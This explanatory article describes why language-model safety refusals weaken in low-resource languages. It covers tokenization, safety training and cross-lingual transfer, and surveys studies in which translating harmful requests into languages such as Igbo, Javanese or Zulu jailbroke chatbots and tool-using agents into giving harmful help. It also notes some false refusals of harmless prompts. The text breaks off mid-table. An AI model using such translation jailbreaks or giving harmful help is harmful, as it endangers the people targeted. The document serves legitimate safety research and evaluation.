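# Why safety protections are weaker in some languages than others

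## How does a language model handle different languages, and where do its refusals come from?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon or defrauding someone, and these refusals are the safety protection that users notice most.

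A model that declines a harmful request in English may answer the same request in Yoruba, Khmer or Somali. The *safety gap* is the difference between a model's safety behaviour in English and in another language on the same requests. Researchers have documented it since 2023. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports from earlier studies that the gap tends to be wider in *low-resource languages*, which have little text available for training. Possible causes are how a model takes in text and how developers train it.

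### From a sentence to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the *tokenizer* cuts it into pieces called tokens, taken from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has a number, and the model works on these numbers rather than on letters or words. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* uses the sentence "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please." as an example. The tokenizers of GPT-4 and GPT-5 both cut it into 13 tokens, with one for each of the eleven words, one for the comma and one for the full stop.

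English comes out this neatly because of how developers build the vocabulary. Most of them use *byte-pair encoding* or a variant of it. The procedure starts with a large collection of text and a short list of single characters or bytes. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, joins them, and adds the result to the list as a new piece. It repeats this until the list reaches a set size. GPT-4's tokenizer has 100,277 entries and GPT-5's has 200,019.

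Tokenizers keep frequent words whole and split rare words into fragments. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) gives the example of *meeting*, which is one token for a recent OpenAI model, while the Swedish *mötet* is two, *mö* and *tet*. Although Swedish is closely related to English and has plenty of text online, all twelve new models that Silfverström tested billed at least 32 percent more for 3,000 sentences in Swedish than for the same sentences in English.

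Tokenizers split text into many more tokens when its script is rare in the training text. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for a plain Latin letter, two for an Arabic or Cyrillic letter, and three for a character of the Ethiopic script or most Indian scripts. Most current tokenizers keep all 256 possible bytes in their vocabulary, so they can represent any text, but a sequence of bytes becomes a single token only if it is frequent in the training text. If that text contains little Amharic, few Ethiopic sequences become single tokens, so the tokenizer falls back on bytes and one character can take two or three tokens. Some languages are at a disadvantage even before the tokenizer joins bytes into tokens, because their text takes more bytes. Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the same text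 is more than four times as long in bytes in Burmese or Tibetan as in Chinese.

The Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR) is an interdisciplinary group that works to improve the representation of underrepresented languages in AI, according to LILT's *Introducing CLEAR* (2026). In a 2026 study, CLEAR gave the example of a sentence that takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam, a language of southern India, and 78 in Amharic, a language of Ethiopia. The model receives the same sentence in six times as many pieces in Amharic as in English, and each piece carries less of the meaning. Across 200 languages, CLEAR found that one model needed up to 17 times as many tokens for one language as for another, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响* (2026).

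Researchers usually measure this with *fertility*, the mean number of tokens per word:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

The Tokyo sentence has a fertility of 13 ÷ 11, or about 1.2, which is typical of English. For Amharic, *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured 8.97 tokens per word with GPT-5's tokenizer and 3.04 with that of Google's Gemma 4. High fertility indicates *fragmentation*, the cutting of words into many short tokens. The most extreme case in the study was N'Ko, a script for the Manding languages of West Africa, for which ten of the eleven tokenizers produced between 10.7 and 10.9 tokens per word. Such similar results suggest that these tokenizers contain almost no joined N'Ko pieces and output the raw bytes instead.

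Fertility has a weakness: someone has to decide what a word is. Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so a count that relies on spaces can treat a whole clause as one word. This may explain part of the most dramatic figure in the literature, from Chiu, in *TokLens*: GPT-2, a model from 2019, used 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English. Newer tokenizers have brought that ratio below four. Many studies avoid the problem by taking a text that exists in both languages and comparing totals:

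token premium = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English, for the same text

In CLEAR's example, the premium is 2 for Malayalam and 6 for Amharic. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) reports the premium for 31 languages, computed on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The premium for Hindi fell from 5.4 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.5 with GPT-5's, while Amharic improved much less, from 10.0 to 6.8. Developers can evidently reduce fragmentation a lot by changing the vocabulary, but the choice of training text may not fully explain the differences between languages. For *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages. The premiums still varied widely when the amount of data and the vocabulary size were equal.

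### Pretraining: where a model learns its languages

*Pretraining* begins once the tokenizer is fixed. The model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and which ideas go together. Later training adds comparatively little knowledge. Câmara argues from earlier experiments that it mostly changes style and format, and that models absorb new facts from it slowly and make more false statements as they do. Later training also keeps the same tokenizer, since a new vocabulary would force the model to relearn its input layer.

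How much a model learns about a language therefore depends heavily on how much of that language is in the pretraining text, and the mix is very uneven. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, is roughly 46 percent English, according to tianpan.co's *The Tokenizer Tax* (2026), a blog post with the same title as CLEAR's study. All other languages, about 7,000 of them, share the rest. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* estimates that leading models serve only a small percentage of these languages effectively. The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text exists in it. Billions of people speak the languages of low- and middle-income countries, yet those languages are underrepresented online, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). Researchers sort languages into *resource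 tiers*, usually high, medium and low, but they disagree about the boundaries between them.

Pretraining alone does not produce a model that refuses. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. It will often answer a question, even when the answer would be harmful, because answers commonly follow questions in the text it learned from.

### Safety training: where refusals come from

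Refusals come from a later stage called *safety training*, which usually combines two methods. In the simpler one, developers pair harmful requests with refusals, which may include a reason or an offer of safer help. The model then learns to predict these replies just as it learned to predict web text. A few thousand good examples can considerably change how it responds.

The other method relies on comparisons. The model produces two answers to one request, and a person, or nowadays often another model that follows written rules, picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives each answer a score. The standard formula ties the scores to the choices:

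probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88 percent. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If judges consistently preferred refusals over harmful help, the model becomes likely to refuse harmful requests. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the judges' comparisons.

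In this process, the model learns a tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden subjects. Like anything a model learns, this tendency is most dependable on inputs that resemble the training examples. Companies often add a *guard model*, a separate model that screens requests or answers for harm. Câmara notes that much of the protection users observe in large assistants comes from such outside filters, so the same model can behave differently when a customer reaches it by another route.

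Most safety training material is in English because the leading American companies write the requests, judge the answers and settle the borderline cases mainly in English. Public datasets are also mostly in English, and researchers who need other languages tend to translate them. For example, *MPO* (2025), a study of multilingual safety training, used Google Translate on a sample of PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of English answer pairs about safety. A 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues, described in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, covered nearly 300 publications and found a persistent and growing language gap in safety research.

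### How a refusal can cross into another language

Models often refuse requests in French or Korean even when developers teach refusals mostly in English. This is an example of *cross-lingual transfer*, in which training in one language changes a model's behaviour in another. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models and found some evidence that English safety training generalises to other languages, though too little to make training in those languages unnecessary.

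The usual explanation starts with the model's use of one set of parameters for all its languages. The same subjects come up in each language, and the pretraining text contains translations, bilingual pages, shared names and borrowed words. Training favours reusing what the model has learned over learning it again for each language, so an English sentence and its French translation tend to produce similar activity in the middle of the network, even though their tokens differ. If safety training ties refusal to this shared activity rather than to particular English words, the model also refuses the French version of a harmful English request, even when the safety data contains no French examples.

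This kind of transfer depends on pretraining. A Somali request has to produce activity in the model close enough to that of its English counterpart, which may not happen if the pretraining text contained little Somali. Transfer can also be partial. *MPO* compared six languages in three models and measured the *reward gap*, which shows how strongly a model favours the safe answer in a pair over the unsafe one. The gap was markedly smaller in the lower-resource languages, so the preference for safe answers was still there but weaker.

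### Scripts, families and distance

Other languages differ from English in several ways that are easy to confuse. A *script* is a writing system, such as Latin, Arabic or Devanagari. A language can be written in more than one script. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and many people type Hindi in Latin letters on their phones. A *language family* is a group of languages that descend from a common ancestor. English and Hindi both belong to the Indo-European family, although they are usually written in different scripts.

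*Typological distance* measures how much two languages differ in structure, regardless of ancestry. Databases such as the *World Atlas of Language Structures* record features like verb position, prefixes and suffixes, and sounds. The simplest measure is the share of features on which two languages differ, out of those recorded for both. Studies choose different features and formulas, so their distances are not always comparable. Typological distance also does not closely follow ancestry. Indonesian is unrelated to English but places the verb between subject and object, as English does, while Hindi is related to English but places the verb at the end.

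### Five candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed five main reasons for the safety gap:

- The pretraining text holds too little of the language for the model to recognise a harmful request as it would in English.
- Developers teach refusals in too few languages, and cross-lingual transfer does not make up for the rest.
- The tokenizer cuts the request into so many fragments that the model fails to recover its meaning.
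- An unfamiliar script separates the request from similar requests in Latin letters.
- The structure of the language is so far from that of English that little of the English training carries over.

These five explanations are hard to tell apart because they tend to apply to the same languages. Amharic, for example, has little text online, and developers have little ready-made safety data in it. It has its own script, puts the verb at the end of the sentence and is not closely related to English. Tokenizers also split it into many small pieces. If a model refuses less often in Amharic, that result alone doesn't show which of the five are responsible.

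These causes also reinforce one another. A shortage of text leaves byte-pair encoding with few frequent sequences to join, which raises fertility, and it makes safety data harder to collect or translate. The problem is worse for a language with its own script, because it cannot share tokens with a language that has more text. Asturian, a small Romance language of northern Spain, is absent from Common Crawl, yet CLEAR found that it benefits from its Latin letters and from the presence of related languages such as Italian, as IT之家 reported.

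The overlap is not complete, however. The token premiums that Câmara measured with GPT-5's tokenizer do not follow script or family in any simple way:

| Language | Script | Family | Token premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | Latin | Indo-European | 1.15 |
| Arabic | Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | 1.19 |
| Swahili | Latin | Niger-Congo | 1.42 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | Indo-European | 1.53 |
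| Somali | Latin | Afro-Asiatic | 1.82 |
| Yoruba | Latin | Niger-Congo | 3.14 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | Afro-Asiatic | 6.76 |

Arabic, Somali and Amharic belong to the same language family but use three different scripts. Yoruba uses Latin letters but adds tone marks and dots that take extra bytes, and it needs more than twice as many tokens as Arabic. The exact figures depend on the text. Roy and colleagues, whose audit Câmara cites, measured 2.37 for Yoruba on a set of programming lessons. Researchers have their best chance of separating the five explanations when they study languages like these, in which one supposed cause is present and another is missing.

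## How large is the safety gap between languages today?

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University translated harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that the model gave harmful help with fewer than 1 percent of the requests in English and 79 percent in low-resource languages. The 79 percent figure counts a request if any of several translations worked, so it is higher than the rate in any single language. The same year, Deng and colleagues found in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

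For the leading models, the safety gap now looks small for plainly harmful chat questions in languages with plenty of text online, such as French and Korean. Large developers now test refusals in several languages before a release. But many models now also act as *agents*, which fetch web pages or use other tools to carry out a task. The gap is large for agents, and largest in low-resource languages such as Igbo and Lao, though those measurements come from commercial models released in 2025. There are few public figures on how the newest models handle ordinary chats in low-resource languages.

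### A small test of an open model

The closest recent counterpart to the 2023 experiments is a modest study, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026). It tested Llama-3.1-8B, an *open-weight* model from Meta whose parameters anyone can download and run, with the same 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A program translated the English requests into the other five languages. A guard model flagged none of the 75 English answers as unsafe, but it flagged 35 of the 375 others, or 9.3 percent. The rate ranged from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali.

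Across all five languages, 24 of the 35 unsafe answers came from the 25 requests that included a passage of background text, and the other 50 requests drew 11. Gaikwad also ran 25 requests for copyrighted text but left them out of the results. The model can reproduce English song lyrics but cannot write fluent Yoruba ones, so differences between languages could reflect its ability rather than its refusals.

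Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The guard model marked eight Swahili answers as unsafe and the English answers to the same requests as safe. If language made no difference, the unsafe answer in each pair would be equally likely to be in either language, and the probability that all eight were in Swahili would be (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. Mislabelling is harder to rule out, since the guard model is small and no native speaker checked its labels.

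Gaikwad takes the drop from 79 percent for GPT-4 to 9.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That comparison is weak because the two experiments used different models, requests and judges, and the 79 percent combines several languages. Llama-3.1-8B also came out in July 2024, less than a year after the GPT-4 test.

### What the developers report

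Developers usually release a new model with a *system card*, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Anthropic tested harmful requests in English, French, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin Chinese. On its own, the model avoided helping with the harm in 94.67 percent of its answers. The share was 99.53 percent on claude.ai, where Anthropic gives the model standing instructions for handling risky subjects. The model refused no harmless requests on its own and 0.34 percent of them on claude.ai.

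These rates pool all seven languages, but they still put a ceiling on the gap. Suppose that each language makes up a seventh of the requests. On claude.ai, 0.47 percent of the answers were harmful. Even if every one of them was in the same language, the rate in that language would be only

7 × 0.47% ≈ 3.3%

For the model on its own, the same calculation gives 7 × 5.33%, or about 37 percent, so the languages could in principle differ widely. Results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), make this less likely. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, mentions only minimal differences between the same seven languages, at an overall rate of 97.84 percent.

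All seven languages on Anthropic's list have plenty of text online. The list doesn't include Swahili, Yoruba or Amharic, so its figures are evidence of a small gap only in languages where other studies would also lead us to expect one.

OpenAI and Google, the other two large developers, publish less about safety in individual languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sorts its main results on harmful requests by category of harm rather than by language. Google reports multilingual safety as a single number, the change from an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives that change as 0.1 percent compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* uses the same format. Two models can score almost the same on such a measure even if both are much less safe in Swahili than in English. Google says in its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) that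 it staggers international launches to leave time for safety work on different languages and regions.

### Agents that fetch web pages

The most detailed recent measurements concern agents. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Each of the 296 harmful requests came with the address of a web page that directly helps with the harm. The models had a tool for fetching pages and an instruction, in English, to first consider whether the request was appropriate and safe.

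A model in this position can prevent harm at two points. It can decline to fetch the page, or it can read the page and then refuse to help. The researchers translated the request, kept everything else in English, and measured both steps:

fetch rate = requests for which the model fetched the page ÷ all harmful requests

harm rate after fetching = harmful final answers ÷ all final answers after a fetch

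Across the ten models, the fetch rate averaged 46.9 percent in English and 67.4 percent in the other six languages, and each model's average was higher in those languages than in English. Four of the ten models are commercial: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Models | Measure (%) | English | Chinese, Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao, Haitian Creole |
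|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models (3–14 billion parameters) | Fetch rate | 61.7 | 75.6 | 92.1 |
| | Harm rate after fetching | 64.3 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
| Two mid-sized open-weight models (27–31 billion) | Fetch rate | 33.1 | 41.0 | 39.9 |
| | Harm rate after fetching | 56.0 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Four commercial models | Fetch rate | 39.1 | 43.7 | 70.9 |
| | Harm rate after fetching | 46.5 | 67.2 | 60.7 |

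Fetching a page is not itself harmful, so the two steps have to be considered together. The commercial models gave harmful answers to 17.7 percent of requests in English, 28.2 percent in Hindi, 30.1 percent in Chinese and 55.3 percent in Igbo, excluding answers that the researchers could not score. The gap is considerable even in Chinese, although the models fetched pages only slightly more often in Chinese than in English. Most of that gap arose because the models refused less often after fetching a page.

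The group averages combine very different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21.3 percent of the requests in English, 23.6 percent in Chinese and 77.4 percent in Igbo. Gemini 2.5 Flash fetched it for every request in Lao and Haitian Creole. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly more cautious in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B had one of the smallest gaps, but once it had the page, it gave harmful answers 77 percent of the time even in English.

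The headline rates also depend on what counts as harmful. Of the 296 requests, 80 are for copyrighted text, and the models fetched the page for 88 percent of those even in English. Without them, the study's figures by category give rates of about 32 percent in English and 57 percent in the other languages, which are lower but slightly further apart.

Poor translation could create a false gap by making requests sound less harmful. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the Igbo requests whose translations passed all three automated checks, the difference in fetch rate between Igbo and English shrank from 27.5 to 23.3 points.

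### Do models simply fetch more pages in other languages?

A model might fetch more pages in Igbo because it uses the tool more readily in that language, whatever the request. To test this, the researchers replaced each harmful request with a harmless one, to summarise the same page. They ran it on the small and the commercial models in five languages and calculated how well each group told the two kinds of request apart:

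selectivity = fetch rate for harmless requests − fetch rate for harmful requests

| Language of the request | Commercial: harmless (%) | Commercial: harmful (%) | Commercial: selectivity (points) | Small open-weight: selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.5 | 39.1 | 56.5 | 35.5 |
| Chinese | 96.1 | 44.0 | 52.1 | 28.0 |
| Hindi | 94.7 | 43.4 | 51.3 | 13.1 |
| Swahili | 96.0 | 55.0 | 41.0 | 4.1 |
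| Igbo | 95.3 | 73.3 | 22.0 | 1.4 |

In Igbo, the small models fetched pages for harmful and harmless requests almost equally often. The commercial models lost more than half of their selectivity, but not all of it.

A general readiness to use the tool explains little of the gap. Between English and Igbo, the odds that a commercial model fetched the page for a harmful request rose about fourfold, while the rate for harmless requests did not change. That rate was already 95.5 percent in English, which left little room for an increase, but a fourfold rise in the odds would still have lifted it to about 99 percent.

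The gap also appears when the user does not supply a web address. In a further test, the commercial models received only the harmful request and an instruction to consult the web. They tried to fetch a page for 14.9 percent of the requests in English, 23.9 percent in Hindi and 57.9 percent in Igbo.

When the researchers also translated the standing instructions and the tool description into the user's language, the commercial models' fetch rates for harmful requests rose by another 6 to 12 points. A company that fully adapts its product for local users might therefore see a wider gap than the one measured in the main experiment.

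The language of the web page mattered much less. When the request was in English and the page was translated, harm rates did not rise consistently, but they did rise when the models had to answer in the page's language. Among requests for which the commercial models fetched the page under both answer-language requirements, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3 percent when the answer had to be in English to 57.4 percent when it had to be in the page's language. Almost all of this increase came from Chinese and Hindi, where it averaged 12.3 percentage points. Across the four languages tested, about half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English.

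### How many harmless answers are refusals?

Once they had fetched a page, the small open-weight models had a lower harm rate in low-resource languages (52.7 percent) than in English (64.3 percent). This may not mean they are safer in those languages, because an answer counts as harmless whenever it gives no harmful help, even if the model simply misunderstood the request.

Nawal and colleagues therefore had another model sort a sample of the harmless answers into refusals and incomprehension. Incomprehension here also includes answers too general to be useful. The rows below do not add up to 100 because a few answers turned out to be at least partly harmful.

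| Language of the request | Small open-weight: refusal (%) | Small open-weight: incomprehension (%) | Commercial: refusal (%) | Commercial: incomprehension (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1 | 23.8 | 90.9 | 5.5 |
| Chinese | 60.8 | 37.5 | 81.6 | 12.9 |
| Hindi | 47.9 | 49.6 | 92.2 | 4.5 |
| Swahili | 43.6 | 54.2 | 82.4 | 12.0 |
| Haitian Creole | 42.1 | 54.2 | 85.5 | 10.0 |
| Igbo | 27.3 | 71.1 | 65.6 | 27.8 |
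| Lao | 23.3 | 71.2 | 88.2 | 8.2 |

For the small models, most harmless answers in the four low-resource languages were not refusals. A separate test suggests that these models often didn't understand the requests. The researchers asked each model to state the goal of each request in English. The small models managed this for 99.2 percent of the English requests but only 10 to 48 percent of those in the low-resource languages. The larger models managed it for 60 to 95 percent of the requests in those languages.

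Together, the two tests show that the small models appeared safer in low-resource languages because they did not understand some of the requests. Excluding copyright, their harm rate on low-resource requests that they understood was 71.0 percent, close to the 67.9 percent for the same requests in English. On requests that they did not understand, the rate fell from 63.8 percent in English to 53.7 percent. If such a model learned more Igbo without also learning to refuse in Igbo, it would probably become more dangerous.

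The fetch rates are the study's most reliable numbers, because software records whether a model used the tool. The harm rates depend on scores assigned by another model, GPT-4o. Native speakers checked 400 of these scores in each of English, Chinese and Hindi, and gave exactly the same score on a five-point scale in 78 to 85 percent of cases. No human checked the scores in the four low-resource languages or the sorting of harmless answers. Some of the vague answers may also have been indirect refusals rather than failures. When the researchers stopped counting such answers as failures in a related test in Chinese and Hindi, the small models' share of failed or language-related answers fell from 51.5 to 34.5 percent.

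### Persian: a gap that refusal rates miss

Safety also includes how a model answers questions it should not refuse. In March 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, examined this in Persian for *Lost in Translation* (2026). Researchers put eight questions about antisemitism and the war with Iran to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, asking each question ten times in each language. ADL reports 800 answers in total, although this design yields 640.

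All four chatbots were less willing in Persian to name and reject antisemitism. One question was whether recent American behaviour toward Iran had been "Jewlike", a translation of a derogatory Persian adjective. In English, Gemini called the word antisemitic, but in Persian it mostly discussed strategy and national interests. Another question was whether Donald Trump was acting as a puppet for the Jews. Grok said in its English answers that there was no credible evidence for this, but in one Persian answer it denied the claim only "in the strictest sense".

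ADL compared the answers by close reading and gives no rates, so the size of this gap is unknown. The researchers worked from machine translations of the Persian answers, and a native speaker reviewed a sample of 20. They also used a Western framework to identify antisemitism. ADL points out that the adjective is common in everyday Persian, and that English text names and rejects antisemitism far more often than Persian text does. A model that has learned from both may simply reproduce that difference.

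Some of the differences involve sources and current events more than attitudes. ADL collected nearly 300 links from ChatGPT's English answers and none from its Persian ones. When the researchers asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini's English answers named the 2026 war and mentioned American casualties, while its Persian answers described what American involvement would probably look like if a war broke out.

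## How much of the measured gap is an error of measurement?

A failure rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. It depends on the model's caution, but also on how hard the requests are to recognise as harmful, how good the translation is, whether the model understood the requests, and who judged the answers. If any of these other factors differs between English and Javanese, the failure rates can differ even if the model is equally cautious in both.

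Measurement error does not explain the whole safety gap, because a gap remains in several studies that check translation or comprehension. But errors often change the size of the measured gap, and sometimes its direction. A bad translation can widen the measured gap by softening a request, or hide a real gap by garbling the request.

### One formula for several causes

Exam boards face a similar problem when one student sits an easy paper and another a hard one. They use *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied this method to safety. The language model takes the place of the student, each harmful prompt is a question, and a safe answer counts as correct:

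P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is the function 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), the same curve that turns reward scores into preferences in safety training. It gives 50 percent when the square bracket is zero, and more when the model's caution exceeds the difficulty of the prompt. The terms are:

- θ (theta), the model's general caution
- δ (delta), how much more or less cautious this model is in the given language than in English
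- β (beta), how difficult the prompt is in English, where a difficult prompt is one that models often answer harmfully
- γ (gamma), the extra difficulty of the language, the same for all models and prompts
- τ (tau), the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language
- α (alpha), how sharply the prompt separates cautious models from less cautious ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

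The formula has no term for translation, comprehension or the judge, so errors in these end up in the three language terms. A mistranslated prompt mainly changes τ. A judge that is too strict with every Javanese answer raises γ. If one model misunderstands Javanese and gives off-topic answers that the judge accepts as safe, its δ goes up and it looks more cautious than it is. The formula can therefore show where something unusual happens, but researchers still have to find out why.

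The split between γ and τ is also approximate. A higher γ with lower τ values for every prompt would fit the same answers equally well. To settle the split, Zhang and colleagues first tried a stricter standard method, but it left them with no usable prompts. They instead picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. When they tested this method on simulated data with realistic values, about 9 percent of the 40 chosen prompts were unsuitable if a quarter of all prompts behaved differently across languages, and 27 percent were unsuitable if half did.

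### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. One model receives the same harmful prompt in English and in Javanese, and α is 1.5.

| Term | English | Javanese |
|---|---|---|
| θ, the model's general caution | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| δ, its change in caution | 0 | −0.3 |
| β, difficulty of the prompt in English | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| γ, difficulty of the language | 0 | 0.5 |
| τ, difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0 | 1.2 |
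| (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Multiplied by α | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| P(safe) | 82% | 18% |

The model usually answers safely in English and unsafely in Javanese, a gap of 64 percentage points. The total in the square bracket falls by 2.0. Only 0.3 of that comes from the model's own lower caution in Javanese, while 0.5 comes from the language and 1.2 from the prompt.

Suppose a native speaker then finds that the Javanese translation had lost the meaning, and correcting it reduces τ to zero. The square bracket becomes 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and the probability of a safe answer rises to 57 percent. A gap of 25 points remains, so the translation error caused more than half of the original gap.

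### Translation explains little on average but a lot in a few cases

For their real data, Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, 315 prompts in ten languages that Deng and colleagues built for their 2023 study. They ran 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the resulting 1.9 million answers.

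After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, 44 percent of the prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34 percent were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was 17 to 27 percent. These figures exclude the 40 prompts with τ held near zero. The hardest combinations of prompt and language more often involved theft or weapons than discrimination or self-harm. But language and type of harm together explained only 8 percent of the variation in τ, so most of the variation was specific to individual prompts.

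Translation quality explained very little of the variation in τ. Four automatic measures of it had an average correlation with τ of about −0.10, which corresponds to about 1 percent of the variation (the correlation squared). Native speakers also rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings explained practically none of the variation. No native speaker rated the translations into Swahili or Javanese, the two languages where unusually hard prompts were most common.

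A low average can hide a few large errors. Six of the 50 most extreme cases that native speakers had rated were severe mistranslations. In one Bengali prompt, "hot-wire" had become "heat", and in another, illegal drugs had become medicine. The models had less reason to refuse these softened requests, but the judge still marked many of the answers as unsafe. The native speakers found noticeable faults in 11 percent of all the translations they rated.

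Culture may account for some of the rest. Native speakers looked at 30 prompts with a perfect translation and an extreme τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned the FBI or American Social Security numbers, and five sounded less threatening or less specific than in English. The speakers did not examine prompts with an ordinary τ, so it is unclear whether 12 out of 30 is unusually many. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) also offers some support for a cultural effect, because prompts adapted to local culture exposed failures that plain translations missed.

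Some of the English prompts are also flawed. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as looking harmless or mostly harmless. One was a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that declines such a prompt is scored as safe, even though it has made a false refusal.

Bad translation can also hide harm. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, compared machine translations into isiXhosa and isiZulu, two South African languages, with conversations that native speakers conducted from corrected translations. The share of conversations that ended in a harmful answer was higher with the native speakers:

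| Language | Machine translation (%) | Native speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 |
| English (nothing to translate) | 72.7 | 88.1 |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation lowered the first set of rates, and the models did produce more irrelevant or garbled text in these two languages. But the English rate rose by 15 points without any translation. Unlike the automated test, the native speakers could adapt to the model's replies, and they worked with three models rather than seven. The gap between English and isiXhosa was 27 points with machine translation and 30 with native speakers, so better translation changed the measured gap very little here.

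### Are some models really less safe in English?

English had the highest failure rate in 22 of the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested: all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the 22 are not independent cases. With one configuration per model, English had the highest failure rate for 6 of 16 models.

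The effect is strongest in Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. When Grok was configured not to reason before answering, the rates were 35.4 and 18.8 percent. DeepSeek's failure rate was about 3 percent across all languages, so its ranking of languages is based on far fewer unsafe answers.

Incomprehension could produce this pattern if Grok simply failed to understand Bengali. The researchers had another model look for such answers in English and three low-resource languages and removed them:

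| Language | Unsafe answers from Grok (%) | After removing incomprehension and blocked answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 15.4 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 12.5 |

The correction is small, but the check defined incomprehension narrowly and counted any answer that engaged with the topic, even vaguely, as understood. Still, it would have to have missed many cases to change the result. For Javanese to reach the English rate, about 28 percent of the remaining Javanese answers would also have to show incomprehension, and the check found only 4 percent.

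Other checks also suggest that the effect is real. Researchers read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from the affected configurations and found detailed, harmful answers in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages. When a different baseline language was chosen, 19 to 22 configurations were still least safe in English. The pattern also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a second set of prompts.

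One main weakness is that both sets of prompts were written in English first, so the requests may be most natural and effective in English. Zhang and colleagues reply that this would affect all models, but the pattern appears in only some model families. The other main weakness is that they checked for incomprehension in Grok and, for comparison, one OpenAI model, but not in DeepSeek or Claude. They also have no explanation for why a model would be less cautious in English.

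An independent test supports part of the finding. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models harmful prompts in English and several African languages, and used three labels for the answers instead of two: harmful, refusal and *deflection*. A deflection neither helps nor refuses, often because the model didn't understand the prompt. The table gives percentages for six of the models and the average of all 16. "African" is the mean of Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba.

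| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: African | Refused: English | Refused: African | Deflected: English | Deflected: African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23.1 | 9.0 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
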